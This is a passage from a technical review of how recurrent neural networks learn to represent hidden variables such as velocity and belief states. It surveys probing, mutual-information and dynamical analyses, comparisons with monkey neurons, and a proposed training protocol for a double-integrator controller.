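A network can compute this height while the ball is still visible and store the result. It needs the velocity for the calculation, but it doesn't have to track the ball behind the rectangle.

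Rajalingham and colleagues trained four classes of network to produce the correct final paddle position. The first class had no other goal. The second also had to report the ball's position while it was visible. The third and fourth had to report it both while it was visible and while it was hidden. One of these used the same output for both periods, and the other used separate outputs. Accurate tracking of the hidden ball was therefore a training goal for these last two classes and did not emerge without training for it.

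Networks in the first class could still carry some information about the hidden ball. Rajalingham and colleagues fitted a linear probe for the ball's position to every network and measured the probe's error while the ball was hidden. They also compared each network's mistakes with those of people. For each of the 200 combinations, they recorded the paddle's average distance above or below the correct height, then correlated these errors between players after removing the effect of the correct height. After a correction for noise, the monkeys' errors correlated with the human errors at 0.89, and the errors of two additional people did so at 0.95.

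Most networks scored lower than the monkeys. A network's accuracy at intercepting the ball explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in its similarity to people and practically none in its similarity to monkeys. The accuracy of the position probe explained 36 and 39 per cent, respectively. The most human-like network had 20 LSTM units, received plain images, and had learned to track the ball with separate outputs for the visible and hidden periods.

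An alternative explanation is that tracking makes a network's errors human-like by making its activity change slowly and smoothly. Rajalingham and colleagues tested this by training more networks to intercept the ball while penalizing fast or abrupt changes in activity. These networks were more human-like than those trained on interception alone, but less so than those trained to track.

#### The velocity of the unseen ball

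Although none of the networks had to report velocity, a linear probe recovered it from their activity, both while the ball was visible and after it disappeared. The probe worked best on the networks trained to track the ball. Across all networks, the strength of the velocity signal while the ball was hidden correlated with interception accuracy (r = 0.57) and with the accuracy of the position probe (r = 0.41).

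Another argument that the tracking networks represent velocity does not depend on the probe. During the hidden period, the network receives no information about the ball, so its next position report must come from its own state. Two balls at the same hidden place with different velocities will soon be in different places, so a network can report both positions correctly only if its state differs between them. A network that does this is using a velocity estimate and a rule for how position changes with velocity. The hidden period is in effect the blanking test described earlier, with the advantage that the networks had trained with such gaps. These networks therefore meet the test for a model, although only for an object that they cannot push.

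The evidence is weaker for the networks trained on interception alone. Rajalingham and colleagues checked that a single image did not reveal the velocity and that the probe was not merely exploiting the ball's position. They did this by measuring how well the probe recovered velocity at each location separately. But the formula above shows that at any given location, the height at which the ball will cross the edge determines the ratio of vertical to horizontal velocity (again without a bounce). A probe could therefore decode some information about velocity from a network that stores only its planned paddle position. This could also contribute to their finding that velocity became easier to decode during the hidden period. An untrained network would have been a useful comparison.

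Some networks also received the output of motion filters modelled on a motion-sensitive area of the brain, so their input already contained some information about velocity. Others received only compressed images, which makes them a better test of whether a network can derive velocity by itself.

This training was open-loop, because the networks' output did not influence the ball and the images did not show the paddle. The study therefore complements Ger and Barak's work. The study's networks can follow motion through a gap in the input, but they never had to account for their own actions when estimating velocity.

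#### Comparison with the monkeys' neurons

Similar errors can come from different internal processes, so Rajalingham, Sohn and Jazayeri (2025), in *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex*, compared the same four classes of network with recordings from 1,889 neurons in two monkeys. The neurons were in a part of the frontal cortex involved in timing and movement. A single linear probe recovered the ball's position from the neurons' combined activity both before and after the ball disappeared. The monkeys often followed the ball with their eyes and moved the paddle towards it, so the signal could have reflected these movements. But after the researchers corrected for them statistically, the decoded position still correlated with the true one at more than 0.6.

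To compare networks with neurons, the researchers calculated how much activity patterns differed between every pair of moments in the task, once for the neurons and once for each network. If two moments produce similar patterns in the monkey's brain, they should also produce similar patterns in a good model of it. The networks trained to track the hidden ball matched the neurons better than the other two classes did. The accuracy of the position probe accounted for 52 per cent of the variation in how well networks matched the neurons, compared with 24 per cent for interception accuracy.

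The tracking networks were slightly worse at the task, so better performance cannot explain this result. The table gives the average distance between the paddle and the ball at the right edge, in degrees of visual angle.

| Player | Average error |
|---|---|
| Monkey P | 0.84 |
| Monkey M | 1.02 |
| Network: interception only | 1.72 |
| Network: also tracks the visible ball | 1.88 |
| Network: tracks throughout, separate outputs | 2.02 |
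| Network: tracks throughout, shared output | 2.25 |

Even among the networks trained only to intercept, those with more information about the hidden ball's position resembled the neurons more closely, and the position probe accounted for 31 per cent of the variation in resemblance. Networks can therefore learn to track the ball, to varying degrees, without being trained to do so.

About a quarter of a second after the ball began to move, a linear probe of the monkeys' neurons could already predict where it would cross the edge, whereas in every network this prediction improved only gradually. Rajalingham and colleagues obtained nearly the same early prediction by decoding position and velocity from the neurons and calculating the crossing point from those. The neurons therefore carried useful velocity information early on, but the researchers caution that decoding alone cannot show whether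 the monkeys used this information to make an early prediction.

### Following a hidden state while nothing happens

*Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues, 2023) includes an informative comparison between trained and untrained networks, although its task does not involve motion. Other researchers had used the task with mice. An odour signals a reward, which arrives 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. In one version, 10 per cent of the odours are not followed by a reward.

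The hidden variable is whether a reward is still on its way, and the probability of this changes while the animal receives no input. Immediately after the odour, the probability is 0.9. If no reward has come by the time half of the expected rewards would have arrived, it is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.1), or about 0.82. After 2.8 seconds it is zero. As with the unseen ball, a network has to update its state correctly without input.

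Hennig and colleagues used networks of 50 GRUs and trained them only to predict future reward. At each step, a network compares its prediction V(t) with the reward r it receives and its own next prediction. The difference,

r + 0.93 V(t+1) − V(t),

is the prediction error, and training reduces its square. In the brain, the activity of dopamine neurons resembles this error. The trained networks reproduced the dopamine patterns that researchers had recorded in mice.

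They then looked for the belief, which they describe as a list of 25 probabilities covering whether the animal is waiting for a reward or for the next odour, and how long it has been waiting. After training, a linear probe explained 61 per cent of the variation in the belief in the version of the task where every odour led to a reward, and 67 per cent in the version with omissions. Before training, when the networks had random weights, the probe explained 38 and 41 per cent, which is more than 60 per cent of each final score.

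Before fitting the probes, Hennig and colleagues added noise to every unit, with a standard deviation equal to 5 per cent of that unit's normal variation. Because this noise scales with each unit's activity, it does not penalize networks whose overall activity is weak, as a fixed level of noise would.

Networks with only two units learned to predict reward accurately, even though a probe recovered much less of the belief from them than from larger networks. The reward prediction is a single number that depends on the 25 probabilities only through one weighted sum, so much of the belief that probes found in the larger networks was not needed to predict reward.

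Hennig and colleagues also tested networks with fixed, random recurrent weights, chosen so that activity lasted longer after each input. They trained only the output weights. With suitable scaling, these networks predicted reward almost as well as fully trained ones, and linear probes could also recover the belief from them. Recovering the belief with a probe therefore doesn't show that a network learned to represent it by training its recurrent weights.

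The trained and frozen networks differed in how long their activity took to return to its resting state after one odour or one reward with no further input, counted in steps of 0.2 seconds. In the version with omissions, the belief returns at about step 15 after an odour, soon after the last possible reward time. After a reward, it returns at about step 10, because the next odour cannot come earlier. Like the belief, every trained network took longer to return after an odour than after a reward. The best frozen networks took about 200 steps in both cases, because their activity faded at a rate unrelated to the task.

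This experiment comes closer than the probes to testing for a model, because it examines how the state changes without input. The test is still coarse, since two return times can match those of the belief even if the activity in between does not. The task also has no actions, so it cannot show whether a network learns the effects of its own behaviour.

The blanking test for the mass on a line should reveal a frozen network with fading memory in the same way. The network's velocity estimate should fade at the network's own rate, even while the mass coasts at constant speed.

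### Stable cycles, and why they complicate velocity probes

The 2026 study *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* examines the coupled system of agent and environment in tasks too complex to describe with equations like those of the double integrator. Its agents navigated 10-by-10 mazes, seeing only the 3-by-3 area around them, or played video games such as CoinRun and Jumper. When an agent reached the goal, the environment returned it to the start, but the network kept its memory. After several attempts, the agents settled into the repeating cycles mentioned earlier, in which the network state traces a closed loop. This happened with simple recurrent units, GRUs and the newer Mamba architecture, and with two very different training methods.

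To measure stability, the researchers started a second run from a slightly shifted joint state and recorded the distance d between the two runs. They then averaged

log [d(t+1)/d(t)]

over 1,000 steps. A negative average means that the runs converge. In a linear system, this number approaches the logarithm of the coupled system's spectral radius over a long run. For the mass on a line, it would be about +0.020 with the position-only rule of gain −0.04, and −0.010 with controller (a). It was mostly negative for the trained agents and positive for networks with random weights.

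The study explains the loops as a response to a regular disturbance. Each return to the start sends the network through a similar sequence of observations, and a network whose activity tends to converge settles into a matching cycle. The network's actions must also produce the observations that keep the loop going. When the researchers replayed recorded observations to networks in 100,000 random starting states, only some of the resulting loops met this condition, and none did in networks with random weights.

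The shape of the loops was related to the agents' behaviour. In the maze, for example, similar routes corresponded to loops in neighbouring regions of the network's state space. The researchers matched weighted sums of the network's activity with weighted sums of route features. In trained agents, the first ten matched pairs had correlations above 0.7. In a random network forced to produce the same actions, the correlations fell sharply after the first three pairs. Together with the transplant experiment described earlier, these results are good evidence that the agents use information about their route. The study did not measure velocity, and it leaves tasks without regular restarts to future work.

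Stable cycles would make it harder to tell whether a walking robot's controller represents velocity. Suppose one joint's position follows sin(ωt) and another's follows cos(ωt). The first joint's velocity is then ω cos(ωt), which is ω times the second joint's position. A linear probe could recover that velocity perfectly from the current positions, even if the controller had no memory. In a steady gait with many joints, the posture usually determines the point in the cycle and therefore every joint's velocity.

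As with the well-controlled mass, random disturbances would break this link. An experimenter could push the robot at unpredictable moments, or fly a drone in gusty wind so that it passes the same point on its course at different velocities.

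## How to follow the representation during training

An experimenter can follow how the velocity representation develops by saving copies of the network's weights (*checkpoints*) at intervals during training and examining each one. The table compares the main measures, including *mutual information*, which quantifies any statistical relation between two variables.

| Measure | What it detects | When it can mislead |
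|---|---|---|
| Loss on long episodes | Whether the mass eventually settles | Friction or an unusual strategy can also make it settle |
| Spectral radius of the coupled system | Stability near the target | Far from the target, where tanh units saturate |
| Effective gain | How strongly the push varies with velocity | When velocity is a fixed multiple of position |
| Velocity probe | How accurately velocity can be read from the network state | When there is no noise, or when the recorded motion differs between checkpoints |
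| Mutual information | Any relation between network state and hidden variable, linear or not | As for the probe, and when the estimator is inaccurate |
| Fixed points and memory timescales | Where the network settles under constant input, and how long its activity lasts | When the memory passes readings along instead of retaining them |
| Interventions | Whether the push depends on the memory | When they remove other information as well |

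The training loss or reward is not enough by itself to track the representation. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, trained agents on hidden automata, machines that move between a finite number of states by rules the agent only partly controls. Allchin compared each agent's reward with the best achievable reward and probed its network for the automaton's true state at every step. Some agents encoded too little of the state, and others encoded it but still controlled the automaton poorly. In rare cases, an agent earned high reward without encoding the state.

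Learning was especially unreliable in automata where no input takes two different states to the same next state. Of 103 such automata in a test set, 86 failed the state probe, and most of those also had weak reward. The double integrator shares this property, but two position readings reveal its full state, so a network that has lost track of the velocity can quickly recover it.

### Stability and effective gain

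Over 50 steps, the position-only rule with a weight of −0.04 has an expected cost of 52, and controller (a) has a cost of 46. Random starting states could easily hide this difference. Over 500 steps, the mass's swings grow about 18,000-fold under the position-only rule and shrink to 0.6 per cent of their initial size under controller (a).

Over long episodes, the worst runs dominate the average loss. A better measure is the average growth per step in the logarithm of the state's distance from the target. The study of stable cycles also used average logarithmic growth, and measuring it doesn't require the environment's equations. With tanh units, the runs should start close to the target so that saturation doesn't distort the result.

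When the equations are known, the spectral radius can be calculated directly from the weights. It is better to do this after every update, because during the plateau the coupled system can be stable at one checkpoint and unstable at a neighbouring one. One update of plain gradient descent can change the position weight zᵀm by about 0.014. With a memory product of 0.02, the system is stable at zᵀm = −0.033 and unstable at −0.047.

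The effective gain becomes ambiguous when a single real eigenvalue λ dominates the motion. The position then changes by the factor λ at every step, so the velocity is (λ − 1) times the position and the push is (λ − 1)² times the position. Inserting both into the formula for the effective gain gives

k1 − (1 − λ)k2 = −(1 − λ)²

This is one equation for two unknowns. With λ = 0.9, the gains (0.05, 0.6), (0.08, 0.9) and (−0.01, 0) all fit the recorded pushes equally well. The last pair describes a position-only rule that pushes the mass away from the target and would make it diverge. It fits because the recorded pushes also point away from the target, slowing the mass as it approaches.

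The ambiguity in the fitted gains is small during the plateau, but after it an experimenter should also report the correlation between position and velocity. Ger and Barak point out that no pair of gains describes the controller if three or more slow components vary independently.

A plateau in the loss is also an unreliable sign of when the network begins to use velocity. Adam can shorten or remove the plateau, so a network with a smooth loss curve may still have learned position and velocity control at different times. Ger and Barak's tracking networks had clear plateaus even though they were trained with Adam. The update at which the spectral radius falls below 1 is a better marker because it does not depend on the shape of the loss curve.

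### Probing when the motion keeps changing

Training changes the policy and therefore the positions and velocities at which the experimenter records the network. Suppose noise limits a velocity probe to an accuracy of 0.1 at every checkpoint. If the recorded velocities have a standard deviation of 1.15, like the starting velocities in Ger and Barak's task, R² is 0.99. If a better controller reduces this standard deviation to 0.1, R² falls to 0.5, although the probe is as accurate as before. In stage 1, the growing swings can instead raise R² without any change in the memory. Reporting the probe's error in units of velocity avoids much of this problem.

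The choice of test data matters more for recurrent agents than for networks without memory, because a recurrent network's state depends on all its earlier inputs. Shuffled positions would therefore not work. *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the data must consist of coherent trajectories that the agent could experience, generated by policies that cover a wide range of interactions.

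One solution is to record a fixed set of trajectories and replay their positions to every checkpoint. This removes the policy's effect on the inputs, but the pushes the network produces during the replay no longer move the mass. Controller (b)'s memory is accurate only when its pushes act on the mass. If the controller receives the replayed positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 of a coasting mass, its velocity estimates from the second reading on are 1, −2, 3 and −8, while the true velocity is always 1.

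The experimenter therefore needs two sets of data. Replayed trajectories show whether a change in the probe's score comes from changes in the motion. In live runs, each checkpoint controls the mass from the same starting states and under the same outside disturbances. These runs show how well the memory works under the conditions in which the network learned to use it. If a probe improves only in live runs, the network may have learned to account for its own pushes, or the motion may have become easier to predict.

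*State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a useful schedule for such measurements, with 40 evenly spaced checkpoints from each of ten training runs per method. The researchers probed both the output of the agent's memory and the encoding of the current observation before it entered the memory. If both probes improved, at least part of the improvement would come from how the agent encodes individual observations. For the mass, the position-only baseline described earlier serves the same purpose.

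That study also scored its probes by description length, which can show that a variable has become easier to extract even if accuracy hardly changes. The researchers fitted a probe to 0.2 per cent of the data and calculated how many bits were needed to encode the next block of correct labels using its predictions. They then added this block to the training data and repeated the process, doubling the block size each time. Velocity has no fixed set of labels, so its probe would have to predict either intervals or a probability density.

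In networks with several layers, the choice of layer to probe also matters. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) probes a transformer at different layers and after different amounts of training. The transformer, which has no recurrent state, learned from recordings of goal-directed behaviour. The accuracy of linear probes for the current subgoal, which the recordings did not label, rose from about 30 to 50 per cent roughly halfway through the layers. Probing only an early layer could therefore have missed much of the representation.

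### Mutual information between the network state and the belief

A linear probe can miss information in a nonlinear form. Lambrechts and colleagues instead measured the mutual information between the network state h and the belief b:

I(h; b) = average of log₂ [ p(h, b) / (p(h) p(b)) ]

The value is zero if h and b are independent. One bit is enough to distinguish two equally likely cases.

Lambrechts and colleagues trained the agents with recurrent Q-learning, the method that Hausknecht and Stone used for Atari games. During training, the agents chose an exploratory action 20 per cent of the time. Each network had two recurrent layers of 32 units and received the previous action along with the current observation. The researchers compared five types of recurrent cell: the LSTM, the GRU, the minimal gated unit (MGU), and two cells designed to hold their state for a long time (BRC and nBRC).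 They did four training runs with each type.

#### The tasks

The T-Maze is the T-shaped maze with a sign described earlier, here with a corridor of 50 or 100 steps. The agent receives a reward of 4 for finding the treasure at the end and a penalty of 0.1 for bumping into a wall. All places in the corridor look the same, so the agent's position there is hidden. The direction of the treasure is also hidden after the first step. In a third version, with a corridor of 50 steps, the agent moves in a random direction 30 per cent of the time.

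In the Mountain Hike, the agent moves across a two-dimensional landscape and receives only a noisy measurement of its altitude. Each move covers a distance of 0.1, with random errors of standard deviation 0.05. The reward is the altitude relative to the summit, which is always negative, so the agent does best by reaching the top quickly while staying on the ridges. In a harder version, the agent starts facing one of four directions and is not told which.

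#### What the estimator does

The exact belief in the T-Maze is a list of probabilities. For the Mountain Hike, Lambrechts and colleagues approximated it with a *particle filter*, a set of sample states that they moved forward with each action and reweighted with each observation.

To estimate mutual information, they trained a separate network T to tell matching pairs of h and b from pairs they had shuffled. The estimate, before conversion to bits, is

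average of T over matching pairs − ln(average of e^T over shuffled pairs)

With exact averages, this value cannexceed the true mutual information, so maximizing it brings the estimate closer to the true value. But the final estimate used the same 10,000 pairs as the training of T, so overfitting could push it above the true value. A poorly trained T would leave it too low.

In the deterministic T-Maze, Lambrechts and colleagues could check their estimates of mutual information against a known limit. An optimal agent passes through 102 equally likely states in the shorter maze, so the mutual information cannot exceed log₂ 102, or 6.67 bits. The estimates reached about 6.5 bits in that maze and about 7.0 in the longer one, where the limit was 7.66. The researchers expect similar accuracy elsewhere but acknowledge that this is difficult to verify for continuous variables.

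#### Variables that matter and variables that do not

Mutual information and reward both rose during training. The following correlations between the two combine measurements from all five cell types throughout training.

| Task | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| T-Maze, 50 steps | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| T-Maze, 100 steps | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| T-Maze, 50 steps, random moves | 0.55 | 0.64 |
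| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Mountain Hike, unknown direction | 0.60 | 0.62 |

Any two quantities that both rise during training will be correlated, so these numbers are weak evidence that better beliefs cause better control. Comparing different cells at the same point in training is more informative. In the T-Mazes, the LSTM had difficulty reaching high rewards and had low mutual information. In the longer maze, the MGU overtook the BRC in both reward and mutual information after about 2,000 episodes.

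No network with less than about 5 bits achieved the maximum reward in the deterministic mazes. To move correctly, the agent needs to remember only one bit, the direction on the sign, because it can see when it has reached the junction. But Q-learning also requires the network to estimate future reward, which depends on the distance to the treasure. Lambrechts and colleagues make the general point that estimating rewards usually takes more information than acting optimally. Ger and Barak's network produces only a push, so there is less need for it to represent the full belief.

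Lambrechts and colleagues tested whether networks discard useless information by adding one or four irrelevant variables. Each drifted at random, and the agent received a noisy measurement of it at every step. In GRU networks, the mutual information between the network state and the relevant variables rose during training, while that between the state and the irrelevant variables fell. With four irrelevant variables in the T-Maze, the state still contained more information about them than about the relevant ones, because they varied so much.

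The other cells generally showed the same pattern, except for the BRC in the T-Maze. Its information about the irrelevant variable did not fall even when there was only one, and its information about the relevant variables did not rise when there were four irrelevant ones. It also failed to earn a high reward.

A change in the agent's behaviour could explain part of the fall. In the shorter maze, an unsuccessful agent can wander for up to 150 steps, while a good one finishes in about 50. An irrelevant variable spreads out less in a shorter episode. By a rough calculation, this could reduce the mutual information by up to 0.8 bits per irrelevant variable, even if the network recorded each variable as accurately as before. But the mutual information with irrelevant variables kept falling long after the GRU agent had found the optimal policy, when its episodes could hardly get shorter. This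 later fall is better evidence that the network was discarding information.

Changes in behaviour could also contribute to the rise in mutual information for relevant variables. Lambrechts and colleagues tested this by varying the probability of a random action from 0 to 1 when they measured the GRU agents. More random actions lowered the mutual information, but it still rose during training, even when every action was random. The network then had no influence on the trajectories, so the rise must have come from changes in the network itself.

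#### Applying mutual information to the mass

Without noise, mutual information would be useless for following how Ger and Barak's linear network comes to represent velocity during training. From the second reading on, the network state determines the velocity exactly even before training, and for continuous variables this generally makes the mutual information infinite.

Independent noise in the recorded activities makes mutual information usable as a measure. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the velocity can be read from the untrained network only to within about 1. If velocity and error are roughly Gaussian, the mutual information is 0.6 bits for velocities with the spread of the starting values. It rises to 3.5 bits if training reduces the error to 0.1, but is only 0.5 bits if the trained controller also reduces the spread of velocities to 0.1. Mutual information measured only on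 the network's own runs could therefore fall from 0.6 to 0.5 bits while the velocity representation became ten times as accurate.

### Fixed points and memory timescales

*Learning Dynamics and Geometry in Recurrent Neural Controllers* (Huang, Singh and Rajan, 2024) followed networks as they learned to balance a pendulum. Some networks received both the angle and the angular velocity, while others received only the angle, so the velocity was hidden from them. Each had 64 recurrent tanh units followed by two small networks, one to choose the torque and one to estimate future reward. Training lasted 100 gradient updates, with 1,024 simulated steps per update.

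The first step was to find the networks' *fixed points*, states that stay the same from one step to the next while the input is constant. A fixed point is stable if nearby states move towards it. In the networks that received only the angle, a stable fixed point linked to the upright pendulum appeared first and gradually moved towards the goal position. An unstable fixed point linked to the hanging pendulum appeared later. The physical pendulum has the opposite stability, since without control it falls away from upright and comes to rest hanging down. Across five training runs, rewards were closer to their final level when the stable fixed point was closer to its final location.

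These fixed points show how the network represents the goal, but they are little evidence about velocity, because both correspond to a pendulum at rest. The activity also formed a ring that followed the angle, but the network received the angle as input, so the ring doesn't show that it represents a hidden variable. Huang and colleagues' plots of the torque at different angles and angular velocities are more relevant. If the torque changes with angular velocity while the angle stays the same, the network uses velocity information. These plots are a nonlinear counterpart of the effective gain. During training, the boundaries between positive and negative torque became sharper, especially in the networks that received the angular velocity.

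For the mass on a line, fixed points would be even less informative. In Ger and Barak's network, zero activity is a fixed point for zero input both before and after training. Training changes whether the coupled system returns to it.

Huang and colleagues also measured how long the network retains its inputs. They approximated the recurrent update by a matrix near the states the network visited and converted each eigenvalue λ into a timescale:

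τ = |1 / ln |λ||

An eigenvalue of 0.5 gives a timescale of 1.4 steps, and 0.9 gives 9.5 steps. In the networks that received only the angle, the five longest timescales first lengthened and then shortened during training. Huang and colleagues call this "explore then compress". They suggest that the agent first collects information over a longer period and later keeps only what the task requires.

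The pendulum's changing behaviour could also contribute to the rise and fall in timescales. Tanh units respond less when saturated, so the eigenvalues depend on the states the network visits as well as on its weights. Huang and colleagues report the timescales only for the networks that don't receive angular velocity. If the other networks showed the same rise and fall, inferring a hidden velocity could not be the cause. Their study covers a single task, which they describe as a first step.

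Timescales can also fail to show a useful memory. Controller (a) uses the previous position to settle the mass, but its recurrent eigenvalues, and therefore its timescales, are zero. Controller (b) has a recurrent eigenvalue of −2, for which the formula gives 1.4 steps, the same as for a memory that halves at every step. The absolute values of the eigenvalues should therefore accompany the timescales.

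A more complete approach compares how whole networks change their state. *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (2026) fits each network's next state as one matrix times its current state plus another matrix times its input. The method, InputDSA, then separates differences in the networks' internal dynamics from differences in how inputs enter them. The study applied it to agents with fixed recurrent weights, but it could also compare successive checkpoints of one network. The inputs must vary independently of the network state, or the fit cannot separate the two matrices. The same problem arises with k1 and k2 when a single slow component dominates.

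### Interventions and matched tasks

The crudest intervention is to erase the network's memory. *Shared Modular Recurrence in Contextual MDPs for Universal Morphology Control* (2025) did this with recurrent agents that controlled robots with different bodies, setting their network states to zero for the first 100 steps of each episode. The agents moved poorly during those steps, then returned to their original level of reward. This shows that the agents needed their memory, but it doesn't show what the memory contained, since it could have held information about the robot's body as well as its velocity.

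Erasing the memory is more informative for the mass. If the experimenter sets the previous network state to zero before every update, the linear network becomes a position-only controller with weight zᵀm. This changes nothing in a network that does not yet use its memory. In controller (a), the swings start to grow by 2 per cent per step, and in controller (b) they double at every step. The experimenter can then shift the represented velocity, as described earlier, to test whether the lost information was about velocity.

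An experimenter can also change the task instead of the network. *Investigating Memory in RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) introduces games that each have a fully observable and a partially observable version. The two versions have the same rules and the same input and action formats, so differences between agents are easier to attribute to missing information. For the mass, the fully observable version would supply the velocity through a second input, which would always be zero in the partially observable version. If a measure changes in the same way in both versions, the change is not specific to inferring velocity.

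### A proposed protocol for the double integrator

The following protocol is a proposal assembled from these studies, not a published experiment. Its expected values come from calculations for linear controllers.

The main networks would use Ger and Barak's training procedure, with ten runs to show how much the results vary. Three more groups would start from the same weights. One would receive the velocity as a second input, one would keep W frozen, and one would train with Adam.

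After every update, the program would record the training loss, the spectral radius of the coupled system, the position weight zᵀm, the weight on the previous reading zᵀWm, and the lengths of z and Wm. The length of Wm measures how strongly the network stores the previous reading, and zᵀWm measures how strongly the output depends on it.

These records also make it possible to find out which weights produce the velocity control. For a small update, the change in zᵀWm is approximately

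(Δz)ᵀWm + zᵀ(ΔW)m + zᵀW(Δm)

Adding up each term over training shows how much of the change came from the output, recurrent and input weights. This would help settle whether stage 2 strengthens the stored velocity or the output's use of it. The calculation covers only the previous reading, so the experimenter should check that the weights on older readings remain small.

At 40 evenly spaced checkpoints, and at every update close to the point where the spectral radius first falls below 1, the experimenter would make three sets of recordings:

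1. Undisturbed runs of 500 steps that start close to the target, to measure whether swings grow or shrink.
2. Runs of 50 steps from a fixed set of starting states, with the same outside pushes every ten steps, to fit the effective gain and a velocity probe.
3. Replays of a fixed set of position sequences, to repeat the probe with identical inputs at every checkpoint.

In the second set, the experimenter should exclude the step immediately after each outside push from the probe's data, because no network could have information about the new velocity yet. Before fitting the probe, the experimenter would add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every recorded activity. Two more sets of runs would test the interventions. In one, the experimenter would erase the memory at every step. In the other, the experimenter would raise the represented velocity by 1 and measure the immediate change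 in the push.

The table gives the expected results at three points in training. They are based on a position-only rule with zᵀm = −0.04, a controller at the border of stability with the same zᵀm, and the fastest linear controller that remembers one reading.

| Measure | Before velocity drives the output | At the border of stability | After fast control develops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost over 50 steps | 52 | 34 | 1.6 |
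| Size of swings after 50 steps, relative to the start | 2.7 | 1 | almost 0 |
| Spectral radius of the coupled system | 1.020 | 1.000 | 0.667 |
| Effective gain (k1, k2) | 0.040, 0 | 0.020, 0.020 | 0.111, 0.667 |
| Spectral radius with the memory erased | 1.020 | 1.020 | 1.155 |
| Change in push when represented velocity rises by 1 | 0 | −0.020 | −0.296 |
| Error of the velocity probe with noise | about 1 | about 1 or less | about 1 or less |

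Real networks will not match these values exactly. For example, the random initial weights already change the push by about 0.01 in either direction when the represented velocity rises. The order of the changes is more important. The push should begin to depend on the represented velocity before the spectral radius falls below 1, and the largest drop in cost should come afterwards.

The velocity probe is the least predictable measure. Reaching the border of stability requires a zᵀWm of only about 0.02. Wm starts with a length of about 0.1, so aligning z and Wm better would be enough, and the probe might hardly improve. Fast control requires a zᵀWm of about 0.3. If z keeps its initial length of 1, Wm must grow to at least three times its initial length, and the probe's error should fall to 0.35 or less. If z grows to a length of 3, Wm can stay as it was and the error can remain near 1.

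If the networks with frozen W become stable at about the same time as those with trainable W, changes in the recurrent weights do not cause the plateau to end. If they take much longer, changes in W speed up the transition. The networks that receive the velocity should remain stable when their memory is erased. With Adam, the plateau may be short or absent, but the spectral radius should still fall below 1 as the push begins to depend on the represented velocity.

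The ten runs will reach the border of stability at different times, so averaging them at each update would make abrupt changes look gradual. Before averaging, it is better to align the runs at the update where the spectral radius falls below 1 for good. To avoid picking a temporary crossing during the zig-zag, the experimenter could require the spectral radius to stay below 1 for the next 100 updates.
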